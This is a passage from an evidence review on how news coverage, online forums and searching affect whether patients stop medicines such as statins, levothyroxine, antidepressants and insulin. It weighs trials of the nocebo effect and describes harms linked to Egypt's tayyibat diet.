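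The Turkish evidence is weaker. Koçaş, Abacı and colleagues (2015), in *The role of media on statin adherence*, followed 908 patients at one hospital who had undergone a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The share with enough tablets for at least half the days was 55% in 2011, 54% in 2012 and 50% in 2013. The researchers linked this fall to news about cholesterol drugs, which they counted through Google. But news items nearly tripled between 2011 and 2012, from 2,320 to 6,210, while adherence hardly changed. Adherence then fell in 2013, when there was slightly less news. It might have fallen anyway as more time passed since the procedure. There was no decline among patients who had tablets for at least 80% of days.

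Other Turkish researchers asked people why they had stopped taking statins. For *Patient characteristics and statin discontinuation-related factors during treatment of hypercholesterolemia* (2016), Tokgozoglu, Ozdemir and colleagues surveyed 532 people who had stopped. The patient had made the decision in 73.7% of cases, and negative information from television was the most common reason. The programs patients mentioned were mostly about damage to the liver, kidneys or muscles. In a national study of people with diabetes, *Utilization of statins and LDL-cholesterol target attainment in Turkish patients*, the media and social environment also came ahead of side effects as a reason for stopping. These surveys show that people are willing to name television as their reason, but not how many would have stopped without it, because the researchers didn't compare them with people who saw the same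 programs and kept taking their statins.

### Levothyroxine: new tablets and news about them

Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand pharmacies switched patients to a new version of Eltroxin, the only brand of levothyroxine the government funded. According to a review, *The Nocebo Effect*, the active ingredient stayed the same but the inert ingredients changed, giving the tablets a different color, size and taste. Reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months.

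Patients were dealing with a new tablet and alarming news at the same time, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. However, Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which reports rose most for the symptoms that television had mentioned. This suggests that the tablet was not the only cause, unless journalists had simply picked the most common symptoms.

A similar crisis followed in France in 2017, when the maker of Levothyrox replaced the lactose in the tablets with mannitol and citric acid. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* reports that the new formula received wide media coverage and that patients reported about 32,000 side effects that year, 42% of all those collected in the country. Researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation but found none.

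But switching brands can have a physical effect. *Hypothyroidism*, another review, describes a shortage of the brand Thyrax in the Netherlands. Among patients who switched to the same dose of another brand, between 24% and 63% had blood results that suggested too high a dose. About 20% of those who stayed on Thyrax had results outside the normal range in either direction. Another study found no change after a switch, so the effect probably depends on the brands.

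In Israel, by contrast, patients began to report problems after Eltroxin's formula changed in 2011, before doctors knew about the change, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. Publicity about the new formula is therefore unlikely to have started those complaints. News probably increased the number of reports in New Zealand and France, but some patients may have had a real problem. These figures count reports of side effects, and many people who report one keep taking the drug.

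### Antidepressants and hormone therapy

An antidepressant switch in New Zealand separates the effect of the news from the effect of the product more clearly. The country's drug-funding agency had moved patients from their usual brand of venlafaxine to a generic called Enlafax. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* describes how print coverage came first and the main television news took up the story five months later. About 679,500 people watched the first television item, in which three patients said that Enlafax had serious side effects, including more suicidal thoughts. Reports of side effects rose after the television coverage, when patients were already taking the new tablets, so the change of product can't explain the timing. Some of the new reports may have come from people who already had symptoms and learned from the news that they could report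 them.

The effect of news is harder to isolate when regulators issue warnings at the same time. Kriegbaum and colleagues cite a British study in which antidepressant use declined after bad publicity in the early 2000s. Regulators were also warning then about suicidal thoughts in young people who took these drugs, and doctors would have followed that advice even without news coverage.

The effect of news coverage is also hard to isolate for menopausal hormone therapy. In 2002, a large American trial was stopped early after finding more breast cancer and heart disease among women taking a combination of hormones, and use of the treatment then fell sharply. Women heard about the trial on the news, but their doctors had also read the results and changed their advice. The fall was mostly a response to the new evidence, and nobody can say how much smaller it would have been with less coverage.

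### The White House warning about paracetamol

At a White House briefing on September 22, 2025, President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), because of a supposed link with autism. This official warning came without new evidence. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* notes that the government also announced a planned change to the drug's label, and that the government's advice contradicted that of the major medical organizations. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a later study that compared siblings whose exposure to the drug before birth differed and found no link.

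Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett tested the effect with an interrupted time series. They used 88,857 visits to American emergency departments by pregnant women and 853,216 by other women, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing*. Cobern (2026) reported that paracetamol orders for pregnant women fell by 16% in the first month and by 10% over the whole period to December 7. That implies a drop of only about 6% after the first month. Orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026). These women are a particularly good control because their orders were for the same drug in the same hospitals.

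The comparison can't separate the effect of the news from that of the official warning, because the news coverage was about the warning. New evidence can't explain the drop, since no new trial results or treatment guidelines appeared in those weeks. Medicine@Brown's *Words Matter* (2026) adds that the briefing influenced doctors as well as patients. A doctor has to order a drug in an emergency department, so the drop could mean that women refused the painkiller or that doctors stopped offering it. Because the drop was in emergency department orders for a short-term painkiller, it provides little evidence about what women took at home or whether people stop taking long-term medicines.

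### How many people react, and do they restart?

The extra people who stopped statins made up a little over 1% of users in Australia and about 2% in the UK. After the Danish tabloid article of 2008, the figure was about 3%, though that estimate is probably too high. France may have had a larger reaction among low-risk patients. Researchers studied these controversies partly because they were famous, so an ordinary critical article probably has a much smaller effect.

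The effect of a story on all users can be small even when its effect on those who saw it is large. In an Australian survey that Schaffer and colleagues cite, 11% of patients who had watched *Catalyst* said they had stopped their cholesterol drugs, and another 12% said they had stopped and restarted. Most Australians did not watch, so a reaction of that size could appear as a change of about 1% in the national figures. People who already doubted the drugs may also have been more likely to watch.

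People at lower risk generally react more, but not in every country:

| Study | Measure | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer and colleagues, Australia | Peak rise in stopping | 72% (no other heart or diabetes drugs) | 31% (three or more other heart drugs) |
| Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, France | Rise in stopping, 2012 to 2013 | 53% | 25% |
| Matthews and colleagues, UK | Odds ratio for stopping | 1.11 (no cardiovascular disease) | 1.12 (cardiovascular disease) |

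The British result may differ because of how the researchers grouped patients. Kriegbaum and colleagues point out that the British study put people with diabetes in the lower-risk group, and that its higher-risk group ranged from people with angina to heart attack survivors. In the Danish data, heart attack survivors reacted much less than the others.

Neither the UK nor the Danish study shows a larger relative effect on new statin users than on long-term users. In the UK, the odds ratio was 1.23 for people who had taken statins continuously for more than a year and 1.10 for those who had taken them for less. In Denmark, the two groups reacted about equally in relative terms, although Kriegbaum and colleagues concluded that new users were more sensitive. Matthews and colleagues suggest that a recent diagnosis keeps new users motivated, while long-term users feel more comfortable about stopping.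 They also found a larger effect in older patients, which the Danish study did not.

It is unclear how many of these people restarted, since researchers can't tell from prescription records who stopped because of the news. In the Australian survey, about half of the viewers who stopped had restarted by the time they answered. Sales recovered within a year of the 2012 story about diabetes and dementia, but had not recovered eight months after *Catalyst*. The British controversy would have led to about 2,200 extra cardiovascular events if people restarted, and about 6,400 if they didn't.

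## How many statin side effects come from expecting them?

After critical news coverage of medicines in New Zealand, more patients reported side effects. Some may have felt worse because they expected to, which is called the nocebo effect. Trials can measure this effect by giving people placebos, which are tablets that contain no drug. In one trial of people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects, symptoms rose about 90% as much on the placebo as on the statin. But the trial did not test whether news coverage had led anyone to expect side effects.

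### How a warning can turn into a symptom

The 62-year-old woman who blames her statin for stiffness after gardening and stops taking it was probably often stiff before. But she has read that statins damage muscles and expects them to damage hers, so she pays more attention to her legs and notices an ache she would normally ignore. bpacnz, a New Zealand organization that advises health professionals on prescribing, similarly says that people who expect harm become more alert to everyday aches, tiredness and changes of mood, and then attribute them to the treatment.

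People usually have some symptom they can notice. In the experiment *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, 31 of 44 people reported at least one symptom two minutes after taking a sham medicine, most often a headache.

Expectation can also change how much something hurts. bpacnz describes a study in which researchers gave people a strong opioid and then a painful stimulus. When the researchers told them the drug would later make them more sensitive to pain, the opioid no longer relieved their pain at all.

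Stopping the tablets then seems to prove that they caused the symptoms. People tend to stop when they feel worst, and symptoms that come and go would probably have eased anyway. If they restart the tablets once they feel well, they can only stay the same or get worse. Patients and doctors who test a drug this way can become wrongly confident that it caused the symptoms.

### Trials in people who had given up on statins

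*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of SAMSON, a British trial designed to avoid this problem. Its 60 participants had stopped taking statins because of symptoms they found intolerable, most often muscle aches, and did not intend to restart. All had developed symptoms within two weeks of starting.

Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month. Four contained atorvastatin, a common statin, at 20 mg a day. Four contained identical-looking placebo tablets, and four were empty. The bottles came in random order, and neither the participants nor the staff running the trial knew which tablets contained the statin. Participants scored their symptoms every day in a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable. Those who found the tablets unbearable could stop taking them for the rest of that month.

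The months with empty bottles show how much people ached without taking any tablets. This matters because someone who aches all the time would score equally badly on statin and placebo.

The average score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. From these scores the researchers calculated a nocebo ratio, which is the rise in symptoms on placebo divided by the rise on the statin:

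(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 / 8.3 = 0.89

The reported figure is 0.90, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded scores. In an average statin month, about half of the 16.3-point symptom score (8.0 points) was present without any tablet. Most of the rest (7.4 points) was a nocebo effect from taking a tablet, and 0.9 points came from the statin itself.

The nocebo ratio of 0.9 is uncertain because SAMSON was small. A rough calculation from the reported p-value (0.388) suggests that the statin's own effect could be between slightly below zero and about 3 points. At 3 points, the ratio would be about 0.7.

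Howard and colleagues originally planned to average the ratios calculated for each person. But some people felt no worse on the statin than without tablets, which made the ratio's denominator zero or negative. The average was 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7, too wide to be useful. On an independent statistician's advice, they instead pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. Changing a trial's main measure partway through is usually a reason for suspicion, but here the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

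Participants stopped taking the tablets early in 21.6% of statin months and 17.2% of placebo months, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.48, 0.85 to 2.62). After they stopped, their symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with placebo. Feeling better soon after stopping is therefore poor evidence that the statin caused the symptoms.

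At the end of the SAMSON trial, a doctor and a nurse went through each participant's results with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including ten who had found some of the trial's tablets intolerable. Another 18 said side effects still kept them from restarting. The trial had no comparison group, so some people might have restarted anyway, as many British patients do after a gap, although these participants had not been planning to.

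A larger British trial, StatinWISE, had similar results. In *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021) recruited, through general practices, 200 people who had stopped a statin or were considering it because of muscle symptoms. Participants took atorvastatin for three two-month periods and placebo for three, in random order, and scored their muscle symptoms from 0 to 10 in the last week of each. The average score was 1.68 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. After adjustment, the difference was −0.11 (−0.36 to 0.14), so any average increase in muscle symptoms from the statin was very small.

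StatinWISE shows that the statin was not the main cause of its participants' symptoms. But the trial had no periods without tablets, so it can't separate nocebo symptoms from ordinary aches.

Of the 113 participants who finished and received their results, 74 had restarted a statin or intended to. That is about two-thirds of those who finished but 37% of the 200 who enrolled, because 86 did not complete the trial. Seventeen people had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them the drug might be contributing to their symptoms. Nine of them planned to restart anyway, perhaps because they found the symptoms easier to accept after measuring them.

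### How often is the statin really the cause?

SAMSON and StatinWISE studied people who already blamed statins for their symptoms, so their results may not apply to other users. An older trial, ASCOT-LLA, included about 10,000 people with high blood pressure, few of whom had ever taken a statin. In *Adverse events associated with un-blinded, but not with blinded, statin therapy*, Gupta, Thompson and colleagues compared what these people reported before and after they learned what they were taking.

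In the first phase, which lasted a median of 3.3 years, participants took either atorvastatin or placebo without knowing which. Muscle problems were about equally common in both groups, at 2.03% a year on the statin and 2.00% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.03, 0.88 to 1.21). The researchers ended this phase early because the statin was working, then told participants what they had been taking and offered everyone atorvastatin. Over about the next two years, 1.26% of statin users and 1.00% of non-users reported muscle problems each year. Allowing for when people started the drug, the hazard ratio was 1.41 (1.10 to 1.79).

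This looks like a nocebo effect, but the second phase was not randomized. People chose whether to take the statin, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Adjusting for age, smoking, diabetes and several other factors made little difference (hazard ratio 1.43).

Oddly, reports fell in both groups once people knew what they were taking, and the gap opened because the drop was larger among people not taking a statin. Perhaps everyone was slightly suspicious of their tablets in the first phase, and those not taking a statin then stopped worrying. Or people may have reported less as the trial went on, for reasons that differed between the groups.

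Gupta and colleagues think the effect may be larger today, because the trial ended before claims about statin side effects became so common. Pfizer, which sold atorvastatin, was the main funder, but the researchers analyzed the data independently.

The most precise estimate of statins' own effect comes from *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools individual patients' records from large statin trials. The paper combined 19 trials in which 123,940 people took a statin or a placebo without knowing which. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1% of the statin group and 26.6% of the placebo group reported muscle pain or weakness.

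Almost all of the difference arose in the first year, when reports of muscle pain were 7% more common on a statin (rate ratio 1.07, 1.04 to 1.10). That is 11 extra reports for every 1,000 people treated for a year. If 11 is a 7% increase, about 160 of those 1,000 people would have reported muscle pain anyway. The statin caused only about one in 15 of the first-year reports among people taking it, or about one in ten at high doses. After the first year, reports were no more common overall on a statin, though a small excess may persist at high doses.

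Statins do cause some muscle pain. At low and moderate doses, the increase appeared in women (rate ratio 1.09) but not in men (1.00). Zachariah and colleagues suggest that women may be more susceptible to negative expectations about medicines, but that would not explain this result, because in a blinded trial expectation should affect the statin and placebo groups equally. The result points to a real drug effect in women or to chance. Chance may explain it, since trials comparing higher with lower doses found no difference between the sexes.

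Statins also cause myopathy, a rare form of muscle damage, in about one extra person per 10,000 each year. Statins caused about two-thirds of the myopathy cases among people in their first year of taking them. So the figure of one in 15 applies to ordinary aches, not to serious muscle damage.

The same collaboration later checked the other side effects listed on statin labels. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested 66 of them, leaving out muscle problems and diabetes, which statins were already known to increase. Only four were clearly more common on a statin than on placebo:

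| Side effect | Extra cases per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Abnormal levels of certain liver enzymes (transaminases) | 9 |
| Other abnormal liver tests | 5 |
| Changes in the urine, such as more protein | 3 |
| Swelling from fluid (edema) | 7 |

The liver results were worse at higher doses, as expected of a real drug effect, but the urine and swelling results were not worse, so the statin may not be their cause. The trials gave no good evidence that statins cause memory loss, depression, poor sleep or sexual problems, all of which appear on labels. The trials could still have missed rare effects or ones that take many years to develop. An editorial, *New Statin-Safety Reassurance*, asks how far the findings apply to South Asian patients. In the trials that recorded ethnicity, about 85% of participants were white.

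The 14 out of 15 muscle complaints that these analyses found were not caused by the statin include ordinary sore backs and pulled muscles as well as any nocebo effects. Only SAMSON separated the two, by including empty bottles, and it had 60 participants. If its results applied more widely, background aches and nocebo would each account for nearly half of the symptoms people feel on a statin.

### Do trials leave out the people who react badly?

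Critics of statins have said that about a fifth of users have side effects, a figure also given in one of the disputed *BMJ* articles of 2013. They argue that trials miss many of these people, partly because of run-in periods. Before some trials began, researchers gave everyone the statin for a few weeks and then enrolled only those who had managed to take it. People whose muscles hurt could drop out before anyone counted them.

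The data do not support this concern, although it is reasonable. Reith and colleagues found that the first-year increase in muscle symptoms was about the same in trials with a statin run-in, a placebo run-in or none. ASCOT-LLA, which had no run-in, found no clear excess of muscle symptoms while people did not know whether they were taking the statin or a placebo.

Critics also say that many trials never asked about muscle pain properly. The methods did vary, since the share of people reporting muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another. But the ratio of muscle symptoms between the statin and placebo groups did not depend on how many symptoms a trial recorded. This puzzled the researchers a little, because recording many unrelated aches should hide a real effect.

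SAMSON and StatinWISE address this criticism most directly because they recruited the people critics say are missing. But people with the worst experiences may not have volunteered to take a statin again, and both trials excluded some patients with signs of dangerous muscle damage. Both also tested only one dose level, which was moderate. SAMSON took only people whose symptoms began within two weeks, so it provides little evidence about pain that starts after six months. The larger trials partly fill this gap, since they followed people for years and found little excess pain after the first year.

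Outside researchers also can't easily check the collaboration's work. The groups that ran the trials shared their data on condition that the collaboration would not pass them on, so anyone else has to ask each group separately. Rory Collins, who called on the *BMJ* to retract its articles, is a member of the collaboration. None of this makes the results wrong, but people who distrust them would find an independent reanalysis more convincing.

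The critics' figure of one in five and the trialists' figure of one in 15 also measure different things. *Statin-Associated Muscle Symptoms and Myotoxicity* explains that studies of everyday practice count everyone who has symptoms while taking a statin, whatever the cause. A fifth of users could have symptoms even if the drug caused very few of those symptoms. The review also notes that the trial results are probabilities for groups. They can't show that a statin is harmless for a particular patient, and her symptoms still need attention.

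### Does the expectation come from the news?

SAMSON's participants had good reason to expect symptoms regardless of news coverage, because they had felt ill on statins before, often on more than one kind. Howard and colleagues list friends and family, the media, the internet and package leaflets as possible sources of expectation, but they did not test which of these had affected anyone. They add that a doctor who responds to a complaint by changing the drug or dose can strengthen the patient's belief that the statin caused the symptoms.

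To test whether a message causes symptoms, researchers need to change the message and keep the treatment the same. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* describes two studies that compared patients who were warned about side effects with patients who were not. Among men taking finasteride, a prostate drug, 43.6% of those warned about sexual side effects reported them, compared with 15.3% of those not warned. For atenolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, the figures were 31% and 16%.

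These differences are large, and a leaflet or chatbot that lists side effects might have a similar influence. But sexual problems are common and embarrassing, so the warning may have made some men more willing to mention a problem they already had.

Witthöft and Rubin (2013), in *Are media warnings about the adverse health effects of modern life self-fulfilling*, showed some participants a film about the health dangers of WiFi and others a control film. They then exposed everyone to a fake WiFi signal. According to EMF-Portal, a database of research on electromagnetic fields, 82 of the 147 participants reported symptoms they blamed on the signal. Those who had watched the WiFi film had more and stronger symptoms, especially if they were anxious.

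Discover's *How to Convince People WiFi Is Making Them Sick* points out that participants had to pay attention to their bodies for 15 minutes, which might produce symptoms by itself. That could explain why so many people felt symptoms, but not why the WiFi film made the symptoms worse. *Are media reports able to cause somatic symptoms attributed to WiFi radiation*, a smaller experiment by Bräscher with 65 people, found that those who saw a negative report tended to consider themselves more sensitive to electromagnetic fields.

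These experiments show that a single film can change what people feel shortly afterwards. They did not involve a medicine, and nobody had to decide whether to stop a treatment they needed.

Evidence about real medicines is less well controlled. One example comes from New Zealand's switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, when television coverage included patients describing their own symptoms. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, side-effect reports rose from 6 a month before any coverage to about 26 a month during the newspaper coverage and about 79 a month during the television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television news had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

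The researchers suggest that television had more influence because viewers could identify with the patients they saw. This is plausible, but television also reached a large audience and came after newspapers had raised doubts, so the personal accounts may not explain the difference. Reports of dizziness rose from almost none to 7 a month, though the television news had not mentioned it, so the coverage may have made people more alert to symptoms in general. There were few reports for a drug switch that affected 45,000 patients, although many people with side effects never report them.

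bpacnz notes that other countries using the new tablets of the thyroid drug Eltroxin did not see the same surge in side-effect reports as New Zealand. Within New Zealand, the regions with the most intense news coverage also had the most reports. Journalists may have written more where more patients were complaining, but the difference between countries is hard to explain by the tablets alone.

News about vaccines seems to have had a similar effect. Emergency visits for headache surged at a German university hospital after reports that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause blood clots in the brain, according to *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis*. Some of these patients would probably have otherwise ignored their headaches, and going to the hospital was a sensible response to the news. The same paper cites surveys in which people who had seen more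 social media posts about vaccine side effects later had worse side effects.

The evidence that news can lead people to stop taking statins comes from studies of separate steps. Some trials show that people who expect side effects from statins also get them from placebos, and other experiments show that alarming messages can produce symptoms. None of these studies randomly assigned statin users to see an alarming story and then recorded both their symptoms and whether they stopped taking the drug.

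## Do searching and scrolling lead people to stop?

People who look up health information online tend to worry more about their statins, and people who worry more tend to take them less reliably. But the worry may come before the search, and the studies so far do not show that searching or scrolling makes people stop. With insulin, though, journalists and health officials have described people who gave it up because of online claims and became critically ill, sometimes within a week. Nobody knows how many people have done this.

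### Countries with more pages about side effects

The weakest evidence compares whole countries. For *Does Googling lead to statin intolerance?* (2018), researchers searched Google as if from 13 countries, using each country's language and an internet connection routed through it. They counted the pages about statin side effects relative to all pages about statins, and compared this ratio with how common statin intolerance was in each country, according to an earlier survey of doctors. The correlation was 0.868, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the points fall on a straight line.

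That is a very strong correlation, but Australia, Canada, the UK and the US had the highest values on both measures. Doctors in those four countries may diagnose intolerance more readily than doctors in the other nine, and English may have more web pages about side effects for an unrelated reason. The correlation would then be high even if no patient had read those pages.

The four countries also share a language, so people there find many of the same pages, which makes the countries closer to one observation than to four. The influence could also run the other way, since people who feel ill on statins write about it, adding more pages. The study measured doctors' estimates of intolerance, not how many patients searched online or stopped taking statins.

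### What people read on forums

*Large Language Model–Based Analysis of Statin Therapy Discussions and Sentiment* (Liu and Liu, 2026) used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to classify 5,328 Reddit posts and comments about statins from January 2022 to May 2025. Side effects came up in 31.9% of them and problems with adherence in 29.8%, including 9.8% that mentioned stopping. Nearly half discussed alternatives to statins, such as diet, exercise or another drug. A quarter were negative about statins, twice as many as were positive. Only 17 explicitly mentioned having no side effects.

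Someone who has just started a statin would get a gloomier picture from these discussions than from the blinded trials, in which statins caused few of the muscle complaints. But the 9.8% figure is not a rate of stopping. People with problems are more likely to post than people without them, and a post that mentions stopping might come from someone who quit years ago, is only considering it, or is advising against it. Researchers also can't check the pharmacy records of anonymous Reddit users, and the data don't include people who read without posting.

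Reddit's search also distorted the sample, because it returned at most 1,000 posts for each keyword and tended to favor newer ones. Liu and Liu found 38 mentions of chatbots, 6 from 2023 and 32 from the first five months of 2025. The lack of any from 2024 probably reflects how the search works more than what people were discussing that year.

The discussions give some idea of what people think influenced their decisions about statins. Laboratory results came up as a factor in 51.9% of discussions, a doctor's recommendation in 38.2%, and online research in 10.8%.

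Forums can also make a side effect look more common than it is. *Patient-Reported Outcomes in Online Communications on Statins, Memory, and Cognition* (Timimi, Ray and colleagues, 2019) studied posts on Inspire, which runs online communities for patients. Of the members who had posted about statins, 22.6% had also posted about memory or thinking, compared with 3.1% of all members and 6.2% of those who had posted about TNF inhibitors, which treat inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis.

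Timimi and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of a side effect, but the large blinded trials found no good evidence that statins cause memory loss. People who post a lot are more likely to have written about any two subjects, and Timimi and colleagues did not consider which subject people wrote about first. Their list of search terms for statins included nystatin, which treats fungal infections, and somatostatin, a hormone. Even so, a worried statin user who read these posts might start to notice each time they forget a name.

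### Students who searched for a relative

Jones, Mukamel and colleagues (2020), in *The costs outweigh the benefits*, asked 212 American undergraduates to imagine an older relative whose doctor had prescribed a statin. The relative did not understand why and had heard from friends that it might be harmful. The students could search the web for up to 90 minutes while a browser add-on logged every page they opened. They then had to advise the relative whether to take the drug.

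Research assistants checked 980 of the pages for 40 items of information that doctors had helped to choose and weight. Jones and colleagues used the results to score each student's exposure to four kinds of information. The odds ratios below give the change in the odds of advising the relative to take the statin for each one-point increase in the exposure score.

| Information the student saw | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
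|---|---|
| Benefits of statins | 2.07 (1.07 to 3.98) |
| Ways to manage side effects | 1.90 (1.06 to 3.41) |
| Misinformation | 1.38 (0.74 to 2.55) |
| Side effects | 1.22 (0.74 to 2.01) |

Students who saw more about side effects were, if anything, slightly more likely to recommend the drug, so the results do not support the paper's subtitle, "seeing side-effects online may decrease adherence to statins". The interval is wide, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

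Only 41% of the students recommended the statin, and those who advised against it mostly cited side effects. Students who saw similar information about side effects may therefore have weighed it differently. Some may also have made up their minds when they read about the friends' warning. The study had no group that gave advice without searching, so it is impossible to tell whether searching discouraged anyone from recommending the statin.

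Jones and colleagues did not assign students to different pages, although they call the study an experiment. A student who already favored the drug could have looked for its benefits, which would produce the same odds ratios. Both of the clearer results are also fragile, because their intervals almost include 1 and the researchers excluded six students as outliers. The researchers could not score YouTube videos or message boards, where some of the most alarming material might be. The students were also advising an imaginary relative about starting a drug, which is very different from stopping one's own.

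### Patients who kept a diary

*Online health information behaviour and its association with statin adherence* (Lim, Ng and colleagues, 2024) studied patients at a Kuala Lumpur clinic who had been prescribed statins and were at high risk of heart disease. For two months, 233 of them used a phone app to record any health information they came across about statins, other heart medicines, complementary remedies, diet or exercise. They then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs and how they took their statin.

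For each entry, patients recorded whether they had been looking for the information. Lim and colleagues classed patients with at least one deliberate search as active seekers, and those with at least one chance encounter, such as a video in a feed, as passively exposed. There were 91 active seekers and 94 passively exposed patients, with 57 patients in both groups.

Active seekers were more concerned about statins (standardized coefficient 0.323, p = 0.023), and patients with more concerns reported lower adherence (−0.337, p < 0.001). A standardized coefficient shows how far one measure moves, in standard deviations, when another rises by one unit on the scale used in the model. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link from searching to adherence through concern:

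0.323 × (−0.337) = −0.109

This indirect link was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and searching had no clear direct link with adherence once the model included concern (p = 0.739). Passive exposure did not predict concern, perceived need for the drug or adherence.

This fits the necessity-concerns framework, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested many possible links, so one result with a p-value just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The full model explained only about 4% of the variation in patients' concern. The researchers also counted someone who searched once in two months the same as someone who searched every day.

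The result for passive exposure does not show that scrolling is harmless. People remember their own searches better than videos they swiped past, so the diaries probably missed many chance encounters. Much of what patients recorded may also have had little to do with statins, since advice about exercise counted. The researchers did not assess whether the information was accurate or whether it was for or against the drugs.

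The study also counted more than stopping as nonadherence. It classified patients as nonadherent if they scored below 54 out of 60 on a questionnaire, and 52.4% did. The researchers did not check pharmacy records, which tend to show a weaker link between worry and nonadherence.

### Does worry come before the search?

A woman who takes a statin and has stiff legs after gardening might search for "statin leg pain" because she already suspects the drug. If she stops taking it a week later, the search will appear to have led her to stop, but she might have stopped anyway. This reverse causation could explain most of the link between searching and nonadherence.

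Lim and colleagues followed patients over time but measured concern and adherence only once, at the end, so they cannot tell whether patients became worried before or after they searched. They suggest that worried patients may be the ones who search. Symptoms do not seem to explain the searching in their data, because 16.5% of active seekers had experienced side effects from a statin, compared with 20.4% of the others. Doubts could still explain it, even in patients without symptoms.

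A mild worry could also lead someone to search online, where other people's stories make them more worried. To measure how much searching contributes to stopping, researchers would need to record patients' concerns first, then their searches, and then whether they collected their next prescription.

In other studies, people who search for health information online are more adherent. *Associations and Pathways Between Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior and Patient Adherence* (Xu, Jia and Wu, 2026) surveyed 7,004 people in rural China. Adherence was 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale for each step up in searching, from never to occasionally to frequently, after adjustment for age, education, health and other factors. The link was weaker among people who used search engines or short-video apps.

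The adherence scale in that study was a single question about how willing people were to change their health habits on a doctor's advice, so it is weak evidence of whether they took their tablets. People who care about their health may also be more likely both to read about it and to follow advice, which would make searching look beneficial.

Searching may also have little effect on most people. *The Effect of E-Health Literacy and Patient–Physician Relationship on Treatment Adherence* cites studies in which people looked up their symptoms online and trusted what they found, but did not start or stop treatment because of it. In the Malaysian study, 19.7% of patients agreed that information from the internet had affected their decision about taking statins. The information could have persuaded them to continue.

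A trial would be the best way to find out whether searching online leads people to stop their medicines, but Jones and colleagues argue that asking new patients to search would be unethical because it might put them off a drug they need.

### Why stopping insulin is dangerous within days

If someone stops a statin and has a heart attack four years later, nobody can say that stopping caused it. The effects of stopping insulin appear much sooner, so individual cases are more informative.

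In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, according to *Diabetes*, from the medical education site AMBOSS. Without insulin, the body can't use blood sugar properly and breaks down fat instead, which releases acids called ketones. These build up in the blood while high blood sugar causes dehydration, leading to diabetic ketoacidosis, which can cause coma and death within days. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so they usually get worse more slowly, but those who depend on injections can also become dangerously ill.

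People often stop medicines for reasons unrelated to anything online. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis From Health Insurance-Requested Non-medical Switching* describes a 20-year-old American woman with type 1 diabetes who went to an emergency room after five days of vomiting, headache and thirst. She had run out of insulin because of problems between her insurer and her pharmacy, and was confused about the replacement. A rise in ketoacidosis is therefore not enough to show that people have been following bad advice.

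### The tayyibat diet

The best-documented online case is a diet called tayyibat. Diaa al-Awady, an Egyptian former anesthesiologist, created the diet and promoted it to his 2.8 million Facebook followers as a replacement for conventional medicine. He banned eggs, chicken and most vegetables but allowed almost unlimited sugar. According to The National (2026), Egyptian authorities said he had told some people with diabetes or high blood pressure that they could reduce or stop their medicines if they followed the diet.

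Egypt's medical syndicate revoked his membership in February 2026, and the health ministry closed his clinic in March (El-Gundy, 2026, *Egypt shuts Nasr City clinic, revokes doctor’s license over misleading medical claims*). He died in April. Egypt banned the publication of his material in May, but it kept spreading. Al Manassa's *Sedition à la carte* (2026) cites an estimate of about 11,600 posts a month about the diet in May and June, with 3.1 billion views. Many of those views will have come from the same people, and some of the posts were presumably warnings.

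New Lines Magazine's *How an Egyptian Doctor’s Fad Diet Turned Deadly* describes several patients, including a 13-year-old girl in Cairo who had been on insulin since she was five. Her mother stopped the injections because of the diet, and a week later the girl was in intensive care with ketoacidosis. She spent four days in a coma, and her doctor filed a police report against the mother. The same doctor treated a 10-year-old boy who had come across videos about the diet himself and decided to follow it. He still believed in the diet after he reached intensive care.

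A 59-year-old woman with diabetes who needed four injections a day stopped taking her medicines for three months and ate large amounts of sugar. She lost weight and thought she was improving, but untreated diabetes also causes weight loss. Her blood sugar was too high for her meter to read. She died, and her daughter blames the diet.

The girl's case is strong evidence that an online claim can lead to serious harm. Her mother gave the diet as her reason, the illness followed within a week, and doctors would expect ketoacidosis when someone who depends on insulin stops taking it. The older woman's case is less certain because the article gives no medical finding on the cause of death. Both accounts come from a magazine, not published case reports with test results.

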